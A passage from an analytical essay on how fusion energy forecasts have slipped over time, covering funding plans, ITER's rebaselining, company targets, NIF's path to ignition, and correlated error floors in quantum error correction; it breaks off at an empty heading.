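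A stranger problem with the commercial group is that at least eleven of its 26 entries are versions of the joke that fusion is always so many years away. One comes from a 2011 book by Francis Chen, who set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, yet it went into the data as a forecast of 50 years. Another comes from a 2018 text that Takeda co-wrote. Takeda and colleagues argue that writers can choose which version of the joke to repeat, so the number reflects their own expectations. This may be partly true, but it can't be true of Chen, who quoted the number to disagree with it.

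The number in the joke has also fallen. It is 50 in all five examples from 1996 to 2011, 40 in the two from 2014 and 2015, and 30 in the three from 2018 to 2020. Some of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion therefore comes from changes in the joke. Without the eleven jokes, the straight-line trend is still not significant (p is about 0.2).

Other entries aren't quite forecasts of what they are listed as forecasting. A 2022 article reported that most fusion companies expected no power on any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest", and this became a forecast of eight years. A 2020 remark about the first sustained fusion reaction, which is a physics result, became a forecast of a demonstration plant. One book by McCracken and Stott appears twice because it said in both 2005 and 2012 that a plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years. These two entries give a slip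 rate of 1, perhaps only because the sentence was not revised.

The largest omission is everything before 1986, which matters because the joke is about the field's whole history. Bhabha's forecast in 1955 pointed to 1975, and the fitted curve in 2022 pointed to 2040. The date therefore slipped 65 years in 67, a rate of 0.97. Starting from the middle of Rose's range instead gives 42 years in 54, or 0.78. Neither figure deserves much weight, since each starts from one man's guess.

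The sample still shows that the wait has not stayed at thirty years, or at any other number. People writing in the mid-2000s were gloomier about fusion than people writing around 2020. A forecast from outside the sample supports this. Half a century after Bhabha's forecast, Chris Llewellyn-Smith, then chair of ITER's council, expected large-scale use of fusion to take "considerably more than thirty years", according to Modern Power Systems. The implied date for a demonstration plant also seems to have held at about 2040 from 2012 to 2022. This is the most encouraging finding in the review, but it is a weak test, because in 2022 that date was still 18 years away and could not yet have been missed.

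Takeda, who co-founded the fusion company Kyoto Fusioneering, repeated the result in May 2026 in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*. He said that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away. He was quoting his old figure, which pointed to 2040, but anyone who counts from 2026 will get 2044, so the date can slip without anyone making a new estimate.

### Government targets

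Governments set targets for particular plants, which makes their dates easier to follow. The clearest ones in Takeda's list are these:

- Britain plans to complete STEP, a plant that would generate electricity, by 2040.
- A 2021 plan from the US National Academies has a pilot plant running by 2040.
- Europe's 2012 roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, from a demonstration plant called DEMO that would follow the experiments at ITER.
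- Researchers at a Japanese demonstration project said in 2022 that a fusion generator should be feasible no later than the 2050s.

By 2019, Europe's target for starting DEMO was "in the 2050s". Because the target had changed from a year to a decade, the slip rate over the previous seven years could be anywhere from zero, if the new target means 2050, to 1.3, if it means 2059.

A history of the US programme published in 2005 mentions 2025 as the target for operating a demonstration plant. If that target was current in 2005, it moved 15 years in the 16 years to 2021, a slip rate of 0.94. But the target may well have been set earlier and already abandoned by 2005, in which case the rate was lower. The 2021 plan is for a pilot plant, which may be an easier goal than a demonstration plant.

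### Company targets

Private companies predict fusion sooner. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, in which three in four companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s.

In November 2014 the BBC reported that the aerospace company Lockheed Martin planned to develop a compact fusion device in less than a decade. That decade ended in 2024, and no private company has yet reached break-even.

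Commonwealth Fusion Systems has slipped less so far. When the company launched in March 2018, the aim was a working pilot plant within 15 years, or by about 2033, according to MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*. In September 2026, the company's chief science officer told Khaleej Times that its first power plant, in Virginia, should connect to the grid in the early 2030s. The slip rate over those eight and a half years is about zero.

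The result looks less impressive from an earlier starting point. In August 2015, researchers at MIT, from which the company later spun out, said a compact tokamak reactor might take as little as ten years, which meant 2025. Less than three years later, the date had moved to 2033. The plant is now due in about 2032, so the date slipped by about seven years between 2015 and 2026, a slip rate of about 0.6. However, the 2015 estimate of "as little as" ten years was a best case, while "within 15 years" sounds more like a commitment.

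SPARC, the company's test machine, comes before the plant. International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems* gives 2027 as the target for net energy. The machine is still due to switch on that same year, according to Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*, which leaves little room for delay. Shankland says SPARC will begin with gentle pulses and work up gradually to pulses that should pass break-even. If it starts late in 2027, net energy could easily slip to 2028.

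A short delay to SPARC, the test machine, need not delay the power plant by as much, because the company is already ordering superconducting tape for the plant's magnets. But this means it is buying parts for the plant before SPARC has shown that the design works.

Helion, a company in Washington state, has the earliest date of all. In October 2026, UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment* reported that Helion was building a plant called Orion and that its stated aim was still to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028. The month before, however, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on when it would sell electricity. A week later, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) described its timeline with Microsoft as uncertain.

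The doubts arise from how much technical work remains. In February 2026 Helion announced that its seventh prototype, Polaris, was the first private machine to achieve measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, and that its plasma had reached 150 million degrees, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Measurable fusion is still some way short of break-even, and further still from a working power station. Helion hopes to make the last step, generating electricity, easier by drawing it directly from the magnetic field as the plasma expands, without a steam turbine. To keep its date, Helion has to start selling power less than three years after that announcement.

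Even people in the field give very different timelines. In May 2026 Gizmodo asked several of them what was holding fusion back. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion energy work at the laboratory that runs the National Ignition Facility, wouldn't choose between "a decade or five". Carlos Romero Talamás, the founder of a fusion startup, thought that within ten years a machine would probably produce more energy than all its equipment consumes. He defended earlier forecasters who had said much the same, arguing that they had assumed adequate and steady funding and never got it.

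## Whether money explains the delay: the 1976 plan and ITER

Romero Talamás defends the old fusion forecasts as conditional forecasts, which hold only under a stated condition, such as a level of funding. If a builder promises a house within a year for £300,000 and the client pays only £100,000, an unfinished house doesn't show whether the builder was right, because nobody knows what he would have done with the full sum.

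Lack of money works best as a defence for forecasters who said in advance how much they would need. American officials attached budgets to their dates in 1976, whereas Bhabha, judging by reports of his 1955 speech, gave none for his twenty-year forecast.

### The 1976 plan

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) came out when the oil crisis and the success of tokamaks had made fusion popular in Washington. Stephen Dean, who chaired the planning, and his colleagues thought the pace of the work depended partly on results in physics and engineering, and partly on how much the country wanted fusion and would pay for it. Since others would set the budget, the planners drew up five schedules, called Logics. The amounts below are in 1978 dollars, and the totals run from 1978 until a demonstration plant opens.

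| Logic | Pace | Highest yearly budget | Total | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | research at an arbitrary level | | | perhaps never |
| II | moderate growth, one step after another | $0.86 billion | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| III | aggressive | $1.04 billion | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| IV | accelerated | $1.33 billion | $14.8 billion | 1993 |
| V | maximum effective effort | over $2 billion | $20.1 billion | about 1990 |

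From Logic II to Logic IV, the total cost of the programme falls as the schedule gets faster, because the laboratories need funding for fewer years. Logic V costs more because it funds many more machines at once, including alternatives to the tokamak.

Logic I is the best-known logic in the plan. The planners wrote that if its pace continued, a practical fusion power system "might never be built". Charts that circulate online often label Logic I "fusion never", which overstates the planners' claim.

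*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists what the government actually provided each year. The next table shows those budgets in 1978 dollars, converted with the price index in the same source, alongside two of the Logics.

| Year | Logic II | Logic III | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 million | $410 million | $332 million |
| 1979 | $291 million | $430 million | $327 million |
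| 1982 | $403 million | $755 million | $328 million |
| 1985 | $415 million | $686 million | $279 million |
| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $173 million |
| 1995 | $600 million | $1,041 million | $166 million |
| 2000 | $855 million | plant already open | $111 million |

In *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues (1990) said that the budget never reached even the cheapest case that led to a reactor. This is true of the period as a whole but not of its first years. From 1978 to 1980, the government spent about $957 million, slightly more than the $923 million in that case, Logic II. Spending fell behind in the 1980s, when Logic II called for steady growth but the real budget shrank.

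By 1998, when the Logic III plant was due to open, the United States had spent $4.6 billion of the $15.5 billion that Logic III required. By 2000 it had spent $4.8 billion of the $12.6 billion that Logic II required by then. At the 2000 budget, paying the rest of Logic II's cost would have taken about a century. The lack of money is enough to explain why no American demonstration plant opened in 2005.

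### The 1980 Act and later targets

The U.S. Congress agreed that money was the obstacle, finding in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980) that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". The Act required an engineering test machine by 1990 and set a national goal of a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. President Carter's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980) gave the target for the plant as 2000.

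Congress said that to get there, the budget would have to grow by 25% in 1982, by another 25% in 1983, and to twice its starting level within seven years. But the Act authorised money only for 1981, and left the amount to another law. Later Congresses were not bound by the planned increases and ignored them.

The Department of Energy, which would have to build the plant, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

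Funding fell short almost at once. The General Accounting Office's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) compared the budgets envisaged in the Act with those Congress passed. In nominal dollars, the 1982 budget was $451 million instead of $493 million, and the 1983 budget was $466 million instead of $616 million, a shortfall of 24%. For 1988, the budget envisaged in the Act was $788 million, but the programme received $331 million.

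By April 1983, the department had given up both the 1990 test machine and the demonstration plant, so the national goal had lasted less than three years as a working plan. The department instead planned to build a single machine, intermediate between the two, and let industry judge whether fusion could be profitable. The General Accounting Office thought that decades would probably pass before anyone knew.

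*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) attributes the cuts to the end of the energy crisis and President Reagan's arrival in 1981. The programme's own timetable probably also contributed. For *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Rowberg (2000) read four decades of congressional reports and found that by 1984 officials were telling Congress that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. He thinks the realisation that a commercial plant was still decades away was a turning point. Congress stopped mentioning target dates, began to steer the programme towards basic science, and gave it less money.

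If Rowberg is right, the lack of money helped delay fusion power, but funding also fell partly because of the delay, so an explanation that blames money alone is incomplete.

New conditional forecasts followed anyway. In 1990, Baldwin and seven co-authors, including Dean, proposed a demonstration plant by about 2020 if the budget reached about $600 million a year, in 1990 dollars, by the mid-1990s. The actual budget in 1995 was about half that.

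In the same year, an official committee recommended a target of 2025, and the department adopted it. The committee assumed the yearly budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, but Congress cut it to $244 million and told the department to stop organising its research around a schedule.

The 2025 target in the history published in 2005 therefore dated from 1990, and the department had dropped it in 1995. The move from 2025 to the National Academies' date of 2040 took 31 years, not 16, which lowers the American programme's slip rate from 0.94 to about 0.5.

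### Whether full funding would have been enough

Nobody tried the 1976 plan with the money it called for, so the shortfall doesn't show that the plan would have worked. Its planners did not think money alone determined the date. For tokamaks under Logic III, the date of the demonstration plant also depended on a technical review due in 1979. The plant would open in 1995 if the results were good, in 1998 in the reference case, and in 2005 in the pessimistic case. If the results were poor, the planners gave no date and proposed to reconsider in 1982.

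That is a range of ten years at a single level of funding. Moving from Logic II to Logic IV, a large increase in funding, brings the date forward by twelve years. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration therefore expected technical results to matter almost as much as money, even without counting the case that has no date. Charts that show only the spending curves omit the effect of technical results.

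One part of the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, was built. It was due to start in mid-1981, and the government paid for it during the years when spending was close to Logic II. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, about eighteen months late. The department then hoped to reach breakeven with it in 1986. Its best plasma in 1988 contained only deuterium, but would have had a gain of about 0.5 with deuterium and tritium. The machine shut down in 1997 without reaching breakeven.

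An eighteen-month delay in a six-year project is ordinary. The failure to reach breakeven is stronger evidence against the claim that underfunding explains fusion's delay, because the machine itself was funded. A defender of that claim could reply that budget cuts hurt later upgrades and that Congress forced the shutdown.

The date for a demonstration plant also slipped in the 1970s, even though the budget was growing. According to Rowberg, officials in 1974 moved the plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. Two years later they told Congress that it couldn't be ready before 2005 to 2010. Over those two years the yearly budget nearly tripled, from $57 million to $166 million. The second change partly reflected a decision to proceed more slowly than the planners would have liked, so it isn't clear evidence against the view that a lack of money explains the delay. But the date still moved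 by about a decade during the best years American fusion funding has had.

From 1978 to 2000, the United States spent $4.8 billion, about as much as it would have spent by 1989 under Logic II. In that plan, the sum would have covered building a machine to follow the Princeton reactor and test ignition. The United States never built one. It planned a compact ignition tokamak in the late 1980s, but Congress refused the construction money in 1988, and the department cancelled the project a few years later.

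This comparison is harsh on the real programme, because half the money buys less than half the progress. Laboratories have to pay their staff and run their existing machines before they can build anything new. In the planners' own figures, operations take up more than half of the total cost in Logics II to IV. A long period of low funding therefore does more damage than the total shortfall suggests. Dean believes that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the compact tokamak had gone ahead. He may be right, but no one can check, and he had been arguing for these budgets since 1976.

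Laser fusion is a fairer test because it had a richer sponsor in the United States, the defence side of the Department of Energy, which paid for most of it. Dean notes that it fared much better than magnetic fusion. Its yearly budget rose from $177 million in 1995 to about $508 million in 1999. In 2004, while the National Ignition Facility was under construction, Dean wrote that it would try to ignite a fuel pellet in about 2010. The facility reached breakeven in December 2022. Even with this funding, the wait was about eighteen years instead of six, an average slip rate of 0.67.

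### ITER

ITER is an even better test, because it is a tokamak and its members committed to building it. Europe pays almost half of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally. The project sets its dates in a "baseline", an agreed plan of what to build, when and at what cost.

The dates for 2016 and 2024 below come from the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). The dates for the 2006 agreement and the 2010 baseline are the ones generally reported. "First operation" means the first plasma in the first three rows and the start of research in the last.

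| Plan | First operation | Slip rate since the previous plan | Deuterium-tritium operation | Slip rate since the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | | | |
| 2010 | 2019 | 0.75 | 2027 | |
| 2016 | 2025 | 1.0 | 2035 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 1.1 | 2039 | 0.5 |

ITER looks like a textbook receding timeline if we measure it by the planned date of first operation, which was ten years away in 2006, nine in 2010, nine in 2016 and ten in 2024. But the planned date for first using deuterium and tritium slipped by four years between 2016 and 2024, which is an ordinary delay.

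Other milestones moved even less between 2016 and 2024. The date for running the magnets at full energy went from 2033 to 2036, a slip rate of about 0.4. The date for fusion with deuterium alone stayed at about 2035. ITER's slip rate over those eight years therefore ranges from zero to 1.1, depending on which milestone is used.

First operation slipped so far partly because its definition changed. Under the 2016 plan, the first plasma would have been a brief hydrogen test at 100,000 amperes, less than 1% of the full current. ITER's engineers would then have stopped to install major parts that weren't ready, in four further stages, and reached full current in 2033. The ITER Organization now says that first plasma would have had "relatively minimal scientific value".

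The 2024 plan leaves out the early first-plasma test. ITER will start with most of those parts already in place, including the divertor, which takes the most intense heat from the plasma. It will then do 27 months of research, ending with long pulses at full current. In the ITER Organization's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, Director-General Pietro Barabaschi compares the old first plasma to a "machine test" on a relatively "naked" machine.

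This is a sensible change, and three to four years is a better measure of the delay to the science than nine. But the smaller figure depends on work that nobody has done yet. The 2016 plan allowed ten years between first plasma and the use of tritium, while the 2024 plan allows five between the start of research and the use of tritium. A more complete machine should need less time, and the project has added more testing before research starts. If five years is too few, the tritium date will slip again, and the slip rate of 0.5 will have been too low.

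The causes that ITER gives have little to do with a lack of money:

- The pandemic closed factories, reduced their workforce, held up shipping and made it harder to inspect parts.
- Some components were the first of their kind and proved harder to make than expected. The largest magnet system has a cold mass of over 6,000 tonnes, against 370 for the current record holder at CERN.
- There were faults in design and manufacturing, and in what ITER calls its "project culture", and some key components needed repairs.
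- The planning for some of the manufacturing and assembly was too optimistic.

ITER doesn't say how many years of delay each cause accounts for. The pandemic can't account for most of them, because ITER was already saying in October 2020 that it would miss its 2025 target. *The ITER Project* (Becoulet, 2024), a set of slides by ITER's chief scientist, describes the state of the repairs in July 2024. One of the wedge-shaped sectors of the vacuum vessel was awaiting repair, another was being machined, and workers were repairing or remaking the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the cold magnets.

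ITER's list leaves out two other familiar explanations, licensing and the sharing of manufacture among many countries, but both affect the project. The 2024 plan splits deuterium-tritium operation into two phases so that the regulator can see how neutrons spread through the building before exposure reaches its full level. The first phase is meant to reach a gain of 10 with about 1% of the neutron exposure in the full specification. Countries contribute mostly components rather than cash, and most don't have to publish what the components cost.

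The new plan also changes the wall that faces the plasma from beryllium to tungsten, but ITER does not give this change as a cause of missing the old plan. Barabaschi's reason for the change is that fusion power plant designers will learn more from a tungsten wall, since none of them intends to use beryllium.

Barabaschi put the additional cost of the delay to the ITER Organization at €5 billion. In July 2024, the members were still reviewing both that figure and the schedule. Under that schedule, as of late 2026, research is about eight years away and the use of tritium about thirteen.

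### How much money can explain

Money explains part of ITER's delay, mainly before construction. In 1990, Baldwin and colleagues expected a decision to build it in the mid-1990s and operation soon after 2000. The partners finished designing the machine but could not agree to build it in the 1990s, for reasons Dean calls mostly financial, and the United States left in 1998. If "soon after 2000" means about 2002, the expected start had slipped by 14 years by the 2006 agreement, and it has slipped by another 18 since.

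On this rough count, money accounts for at most 14 of the 32 years. The true share is probably lower, since the partners also had to agree on a design and a site. But it could be somewhat higher if a bigger budget after 2006 would have paid for spare parts and earlier tests that caught some of the faults.

We can't calculate how much of the delay in building an American demonstration plant came from a lack of money. Funding was too low to build the plant even if the physics had allowed it, so the record can't show whether the physics would have allowed it. Money explains little about why the forecasts of the 1950s were wrong. Baldwin and colleagues recall that heat escaped from plasmas in many more ways than physicists had expected, and a larger budget would at best have revealed this sooner.

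The defence is therefore legitimate, but anyone who excuses the 1998 date because its condition wasn't met can't also cite that date as evidence that fusion was 22 years away in 1976.

A conditional forecast is testable only if its condition is precise enough for a stranger to check. "Adequate funding" is too vague, because a forecaster can always say afterwards that the funding was inadequate. The 1976 plan was much more specific. It gave a budget for every year in constant dollars, and listed the machines the money would pay for and the technical results the planners were counting on. It also gave different dates for different budgets, so that a partial shortfall would change the predicted date instead of voiding the forecast.

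Early milestones are especially useful because they can come due while the funding condition still holds. The Princeton reactor's start in 1981 was one of these, and without it nothing in the plan could be tested. If a forecast's first milestone is twenty years away, funding may fall short before the forecast can be tested.

The planners did not include the chance that the money would come, which a government also needs to know when choosing between fusion and other energy sources. If there is a 50% chance that a plant opens on time with full funding, a 20% chance of full funding, and almost no chance of opening on time without it, then the overall chance that the plant opens on time is about 10%. By 1990, Congress had declined to fund either the 1976 plan or its own 1980 Act, so a forecast that depended on doubling the budget should have come with low odds. Each forecast may have been reasonable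 given its assumptions, but anyone who read them as unconditional arrival dates would have seen the opening date move from 1998 to 2000, and then to 2020 or 2025.

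## Difficulties that appear only when a device is made larger

With more money in the 1950s, fusion researchers would mainly have discovered their mistakes sooner, and only by building bigger machines, because some problems can't be seen in small ones. An effect may be too weak to notice in a small device but grow with size, or it may be present from the start but masked by a worse problem. Either way, a forecast based on the small device leaves out work that nobody yet knows is needed.

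### Plasmas that leaked

Spitzer designed his first machine at Princeton as if a plasma were a collection of independent particles, each moving smoothly along a magnetic field line. According to IFP, the machine reached about half the temperature he expected and lost its plasma much faster than predicted. His second machine reached a million degrees, but the plasma still escaped quickly.

The particles in a plasma push and pull on one another, and their motion creates electric currents that change the magnetic field holding them. This can cause an instability, in which a small kink in the plasma strengthens itself until the plasma hits the wall. Physicists developed a new theory, magnetohydrodynamics, which treats the plasma as a fluid that conducts electricity. It explained many instabilities, but knowing why one occurred did not always help physicists prevent it. The physicist Harold Furth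 recalled that people calculated wonderful machines that "didn't work worth a damn" when they turned them on.

Even a plasma without violent instabilities lost heat too fast. In a magnetic field, a charged particle circles a field line and moves sideways only when it collides with another particle. Hot particles collide less often, so theory predicted that a hotter plasma would leak more slowly. Experiments showed the reverse. The results were closer to a rule of thumb that David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s after studying electric arcs. If D is the speed at which plasma spreads across the field, n its density, T its temperature and B the strength of the field, the two rules are:

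Collisions: D ∝ n ÷ (B²√T)

Bohm: D ∝ T ÷ B

Spitzer's machines ran at about a million degrees, and a reactor needs about a hundred million. Over that range, the collision rule predicts that the leak slows by a factor of ten, while Bohm's predicts that it speeds up by a factor of a hundred. A designer who used the wrong rule would misjudge the change by a factor of a thousand. The faster leak comes from turbulence, small swirls in the plasma that carry heat outwards much faster than collisions do.

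The first remedy was the tokamak, a Soviet design that most physicists elsewhere had dismissed as too cumbersome. In 1968 Soviet researchers announced that their tokamaks had held plasma for up to 20 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond in Spitzer's third machine. Foreign physicists suspected that a few stray fast particles had distorted the measurements, as at ZETA. A British team took a new laser thermometer to the Soviet Union and confirmed the result in 1969.

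Nobody knew why tokamaks worked so well. Researchers built them in many sizes and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the results. According to these laws, doubling a tokamak's radius might make the plasma hold its heat four times as long. Researchers could therefore compensate for turbulence without understanding it by building larger machines, which is a large part of why tokamaks became so big and expensive. But a scaling law only summarises results from the machines it was fitted to, so it can't predict a problem that none of them was large enough to show.

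### Disruptions and edge bursts

In 1982 West German researchers accidentally discovered a way of running a tokamak, now called H-mode, in which the plasma held its heat much better. A thin layer at the plasma's edge acts as insulation. H-mode also brought a new problem, because pressure builds up behind this layer until the edge gives way and releases a burst of heat and particles. The layer then forms again and the cycle repeats.

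In a disruption, the whole plasma loses its confinement and, within thousandths of a second, dumps its heat and electric current into the machine. Experimenters on small tokamaks can treat disruptions as a nuisance and start again.

Larger machines are less able to withstand bursts of heat from the plasma, because the stored heat grows faster than the area of the wall that has to absorb it. ITER is about twice as large as JET in each direction, so its wall has roughly four times the area. But its designers expect its plasma to hold about 350 MJ of heat, compared with roughly 10 MJ in JET, because it will have a higher pressure as well as a larger volume. That is 35 times the energy on four times the area, or nearly nine times as much per square metre, so the kind of burst that barely marks JET's wall could melt part of ITER's.

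ITER's engineers plan to use extra magnet coils to make the plasma's edge leak steadily instead of in bursts, and frozen fuel pellets to set off many small bursts in place of a few big ones. If a disruption begins, they will fire shattered frozen pellets into the plasma to make it radiate its heat evenly over the wall. These methods have worked to varying degrees in smaller tokamaks, but nobody can test them at ITER's stored energy until ITER runs. Its delays so far have come largely from construction problems, including defective parts, so any unexpected problems with its plasma have yet to appear.

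### The National Ignition Facility

When NIF began its experiments, computer models predicted ignition, but its first ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without achieving it. The best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy from laser pulses of more than a million joules, a yield far below 1% of the laser energy.

The lasers enter a small gold-lined cylinder through holes in its ends and heat its walls, which emit the X-rays that crush the fuel capsule inside. The light also turns the gas in the cylinder into plasma, and then has to pass through it. Waves in that plasma scattered some of the light back out, and energy moved from one beam to another where they crossed. The capsule therefore received less energy than planned and was pushed harder from some directions than from others.

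Experiments on earlier lasers had only partly revealed the problem. Nova, NIF's predecessor at the same laboratory, delivered some tens of kilojoules to much smaller targets. The scattering can grow exponentially with the length of plasma the light crosses, so a loss that was tolerable in a short cylinder became serious in a long one.

Uneven pressure matters because the capsule shrinks so much. If its radius falls to a thirtieth of the original, its wall travels inwards by 29 times the final radius. If one side moves 1% faster than the other, the distances they travel differ by 29% of the final radius. The fuel then becomes lopsided, and much of the energy goes into moving it instead of heating it. Small ripples in the shell also grow as it accelerates, and mix cold shell material into the fuel.

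The researchers changed the pulse to make the shell more stable, although this reduced compression somewhat. They also put less gas in the cylinder, switched to capsules made of diamond-like carbon, and adjusted the beams to even out the pressure. Progress was slow, and in 2018 Windridge reported a record output that was still less than a thirtieth of the amount needed for ignition.

On 5 December 2022, a fusion target released more energy than the laser delivered to it for the first time. The laser delivered 2.05 MJ and the target released 3.15 MJ. The laser is usually estimated to have drawn about 300 MJ from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. The record, set in April 2025, is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, or about 3% of the electricity if the laser drew the same amount.

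NIF needed only slightly more laser energy for ignition than its 1.8 MJ design figure, so most of the ten-year delay came from learning how to use the machine. Researchers are still using what they learn to raise its yield. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* describes a change to the tungsten in the capsule's shell, which shields the fuel from premature heating. The tungsten had been in a layer with sharp boundaries, and computer simulations suggested that the sudden changes in density at those boundaries were causing shell and fuel to mix. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. These capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old design, and one of them released 8.6 MJ.

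A shot in the summer of 2025 is better evidence that NIF has gained some margin for error. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) reports that researchers from Los Alamos cut windows in the cylinder's wall to let X-rays out. The shot still released 2.4 MJ, although Brian Haines, one of the designers, said that the smallest disturbance or loss of energy could have prevented ignition.

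### Error correction and independent errors

Quantum error correction has an explicit rule for what happens as a device grows. Below the threshold, the logical error rate of a surface code is roughly

ε ≈ A × (p ÷ p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, d is the code distance and A is a constant. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors, so it fails only if at least four occur in the wrong places. If errors are independent, the chance of four at once is roughly the chance of one raised to the fourth power, which is why the exponent is (d + 1)/2.

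The table uses an assumed threshold of 1% and sets A to 3%, which fits Google's results below. It compares physical error rates of 0.2%, a fifth of the threshold, and 1.5%.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical error rate if p = 0.2% | Logical error rate if p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.12% | 7% |
| 5 | 49 | 0.024% | 10% |
| 7 | 97 | 0.005% | 15% |

With the better hardware, each step up in distance divides the logical error rate by five, a number called the suppression factor. With the worse hardware, each step multiplies the error rate by 1.5. (The formula is only a rough guide above the threshold, where the error rate eventually levels off at a coin toss.)

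If a single event causes errors in dozens of neighbouring qubits, the chance of four errors at once is no longer tiny, because it is at least the chance of that event, however large the code distance d is. The logical error rate then falls as the code grows until it reaches a floor set by such events, and adding more qubits does little to lower that floor.

A small code can't reveal a low floor on the error rate, because it fails too often for other reasons. *Exponential suppression of bit or phase flip errors with repetitive error correction* (2021) reported the first encouraging results, from an experiment on Google's superconducting qubits. Almost all of the physical errors it detected were confined to one place and time, and logical errors fell exponentially as the code grew from 5 qubits to 21. The experiment used a repetition code, which is useless for real quantum algorithms because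 it corrects only one of the two basic types of qubit error. But it is good for finding floors, because it reaches very low error rates with few qubits.

The next experiment, reported in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), extended the repetition code to distance 25, and the logical error rate reached a floor of about 1.7 in a million per cycle. The main suspected cause was high-energy particles, such as cosmic rays, which struck the chip about once every ten seconds. The 2021 paper had identified them as a future problem.

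A particle that hits a superconducting chip sends vibrations through it, which break up the paired electrons that carry current without resistance. The loose electrons can then drain energy from the qubits. According to *Qubit error bursts in superconducting quantum processors of Quantum Inspire* (2026), one particle can make most of the qubits on a processor lose energy. To counter this, Google built a barrier into each qubit's junction, the thin gap where loose electrons do their damage, so that most of them could not cross.

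### Willow and its remaining floor

Google tested the improved chips in the Willow experiment, published in December 2024. The distance-7 code on its 105-qubit chip had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle, and each step up in distance divided the error rate by 2.14. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. This was the first clear demonstration that a larger surface code could outperform a smaller one by the margin expected below the threshold.

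This code had an error in about one in 700 cycles (0.143%), too often to reveal a fault that occurs once in billions of cycles. To look for such rare faults, the experimenters ran a distance-29 repetition code on a similar 72-qubit chip for 20 billion cycles, or about five and a half hours. The old error floor had gone, but they found a new one at about one error in ten billion cycles. Six large bursts caused the worst failures. Each affected about 30 neighbouring qubits and faded with a time constant of about 400 microseconds. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports that the floor was many orders of magnitude higher than expected and that its cause was unknown.

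Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), also at Google, offered a plausible explanation in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*. They monitored 60 qubits for two hours and found 101 bursts. The barriers kept most of the loose electrons out, but loose electrons near a junction still lowered the qubit's frequency by up to 3 MHz for about a millisecond. A 1 MHz shift is enough to turn a qubit's phase through a full circle in one error-correction cycle. The earlier chips probably had the same fault, but energy loss had masked it.

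The team then reproduced the fault deliberately. A shift of 2 MHz raised the probability that the code would detect an error by about 35%. With extra control pulses that cancel slow shifts, the increase was only 5%, and real particle strikes caused bursts lasting about 10 microseconds instead of a millisecond. Kurilovich and colleagues warn that this remedy may not work directly for other codes. They expect the chips to need changes too, such as traps that stop the vibrations from spreading.

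Several other faults break the assumption of independent errors, and some grow more serious with size:

- **Leakage** occurs when a qubit jumps to an energy level that is neither its 0 nor its 1, and goes on to disturb its neighbours. In the Willow experiment, removing leakage made little difference to a distance-3 code but raised the suppression factor by 35% when the experimenters compared distance 3 with distance 5. A team with only the smaller code might have decided that leakage hardly mattered.
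- **Material defects** in the chip can drift into tune with a qubit and absorb its energy. Google forecasts where the defects will be and sets the qubits' frequencies to avoid them. One defect moved faster than the forecast and disturbed a distance-3 code, but the distance-5 code largely suppressed the effect, so here a larger code helps.
- **Crosstalk** is unwanted interaction between qubits or their control signals. The fraction of checks that detected an error rose from 7.7% at distance 3 to 8.7% at distance 7, partly because of stray connections between qubits. Google expects this rise to level off in larger chips.

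Wiring and cooling cause problems in larger quantum computers. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) found that machines with 20 qubits had about ten times the error rate of two-qubit machines, equivalent to losing seven years of progress. Qubits differ slightly from one another, and each added qubit needs more control signals, which can interfere with one another. Willow, with 105 qubits, shows that better design and calibration can overcome these problems in a larger machine. But the National Academies also expected superconducting machines to reach a practical limit at around 1,000 qubits, because the control lines would no longer fit in the refrigerator.

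Their proposed remedy was to connect many smaller modules, but the links between modules need low error rates too, and repairing a faulty module means warming it up and cooling it down again. Vibration from the cooling system can also cause bursts of errors. Binney, Pinckney and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits*, developed a way to tell these bursts from those caused by radiation, since the two need different remedies.

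### Results in 2026

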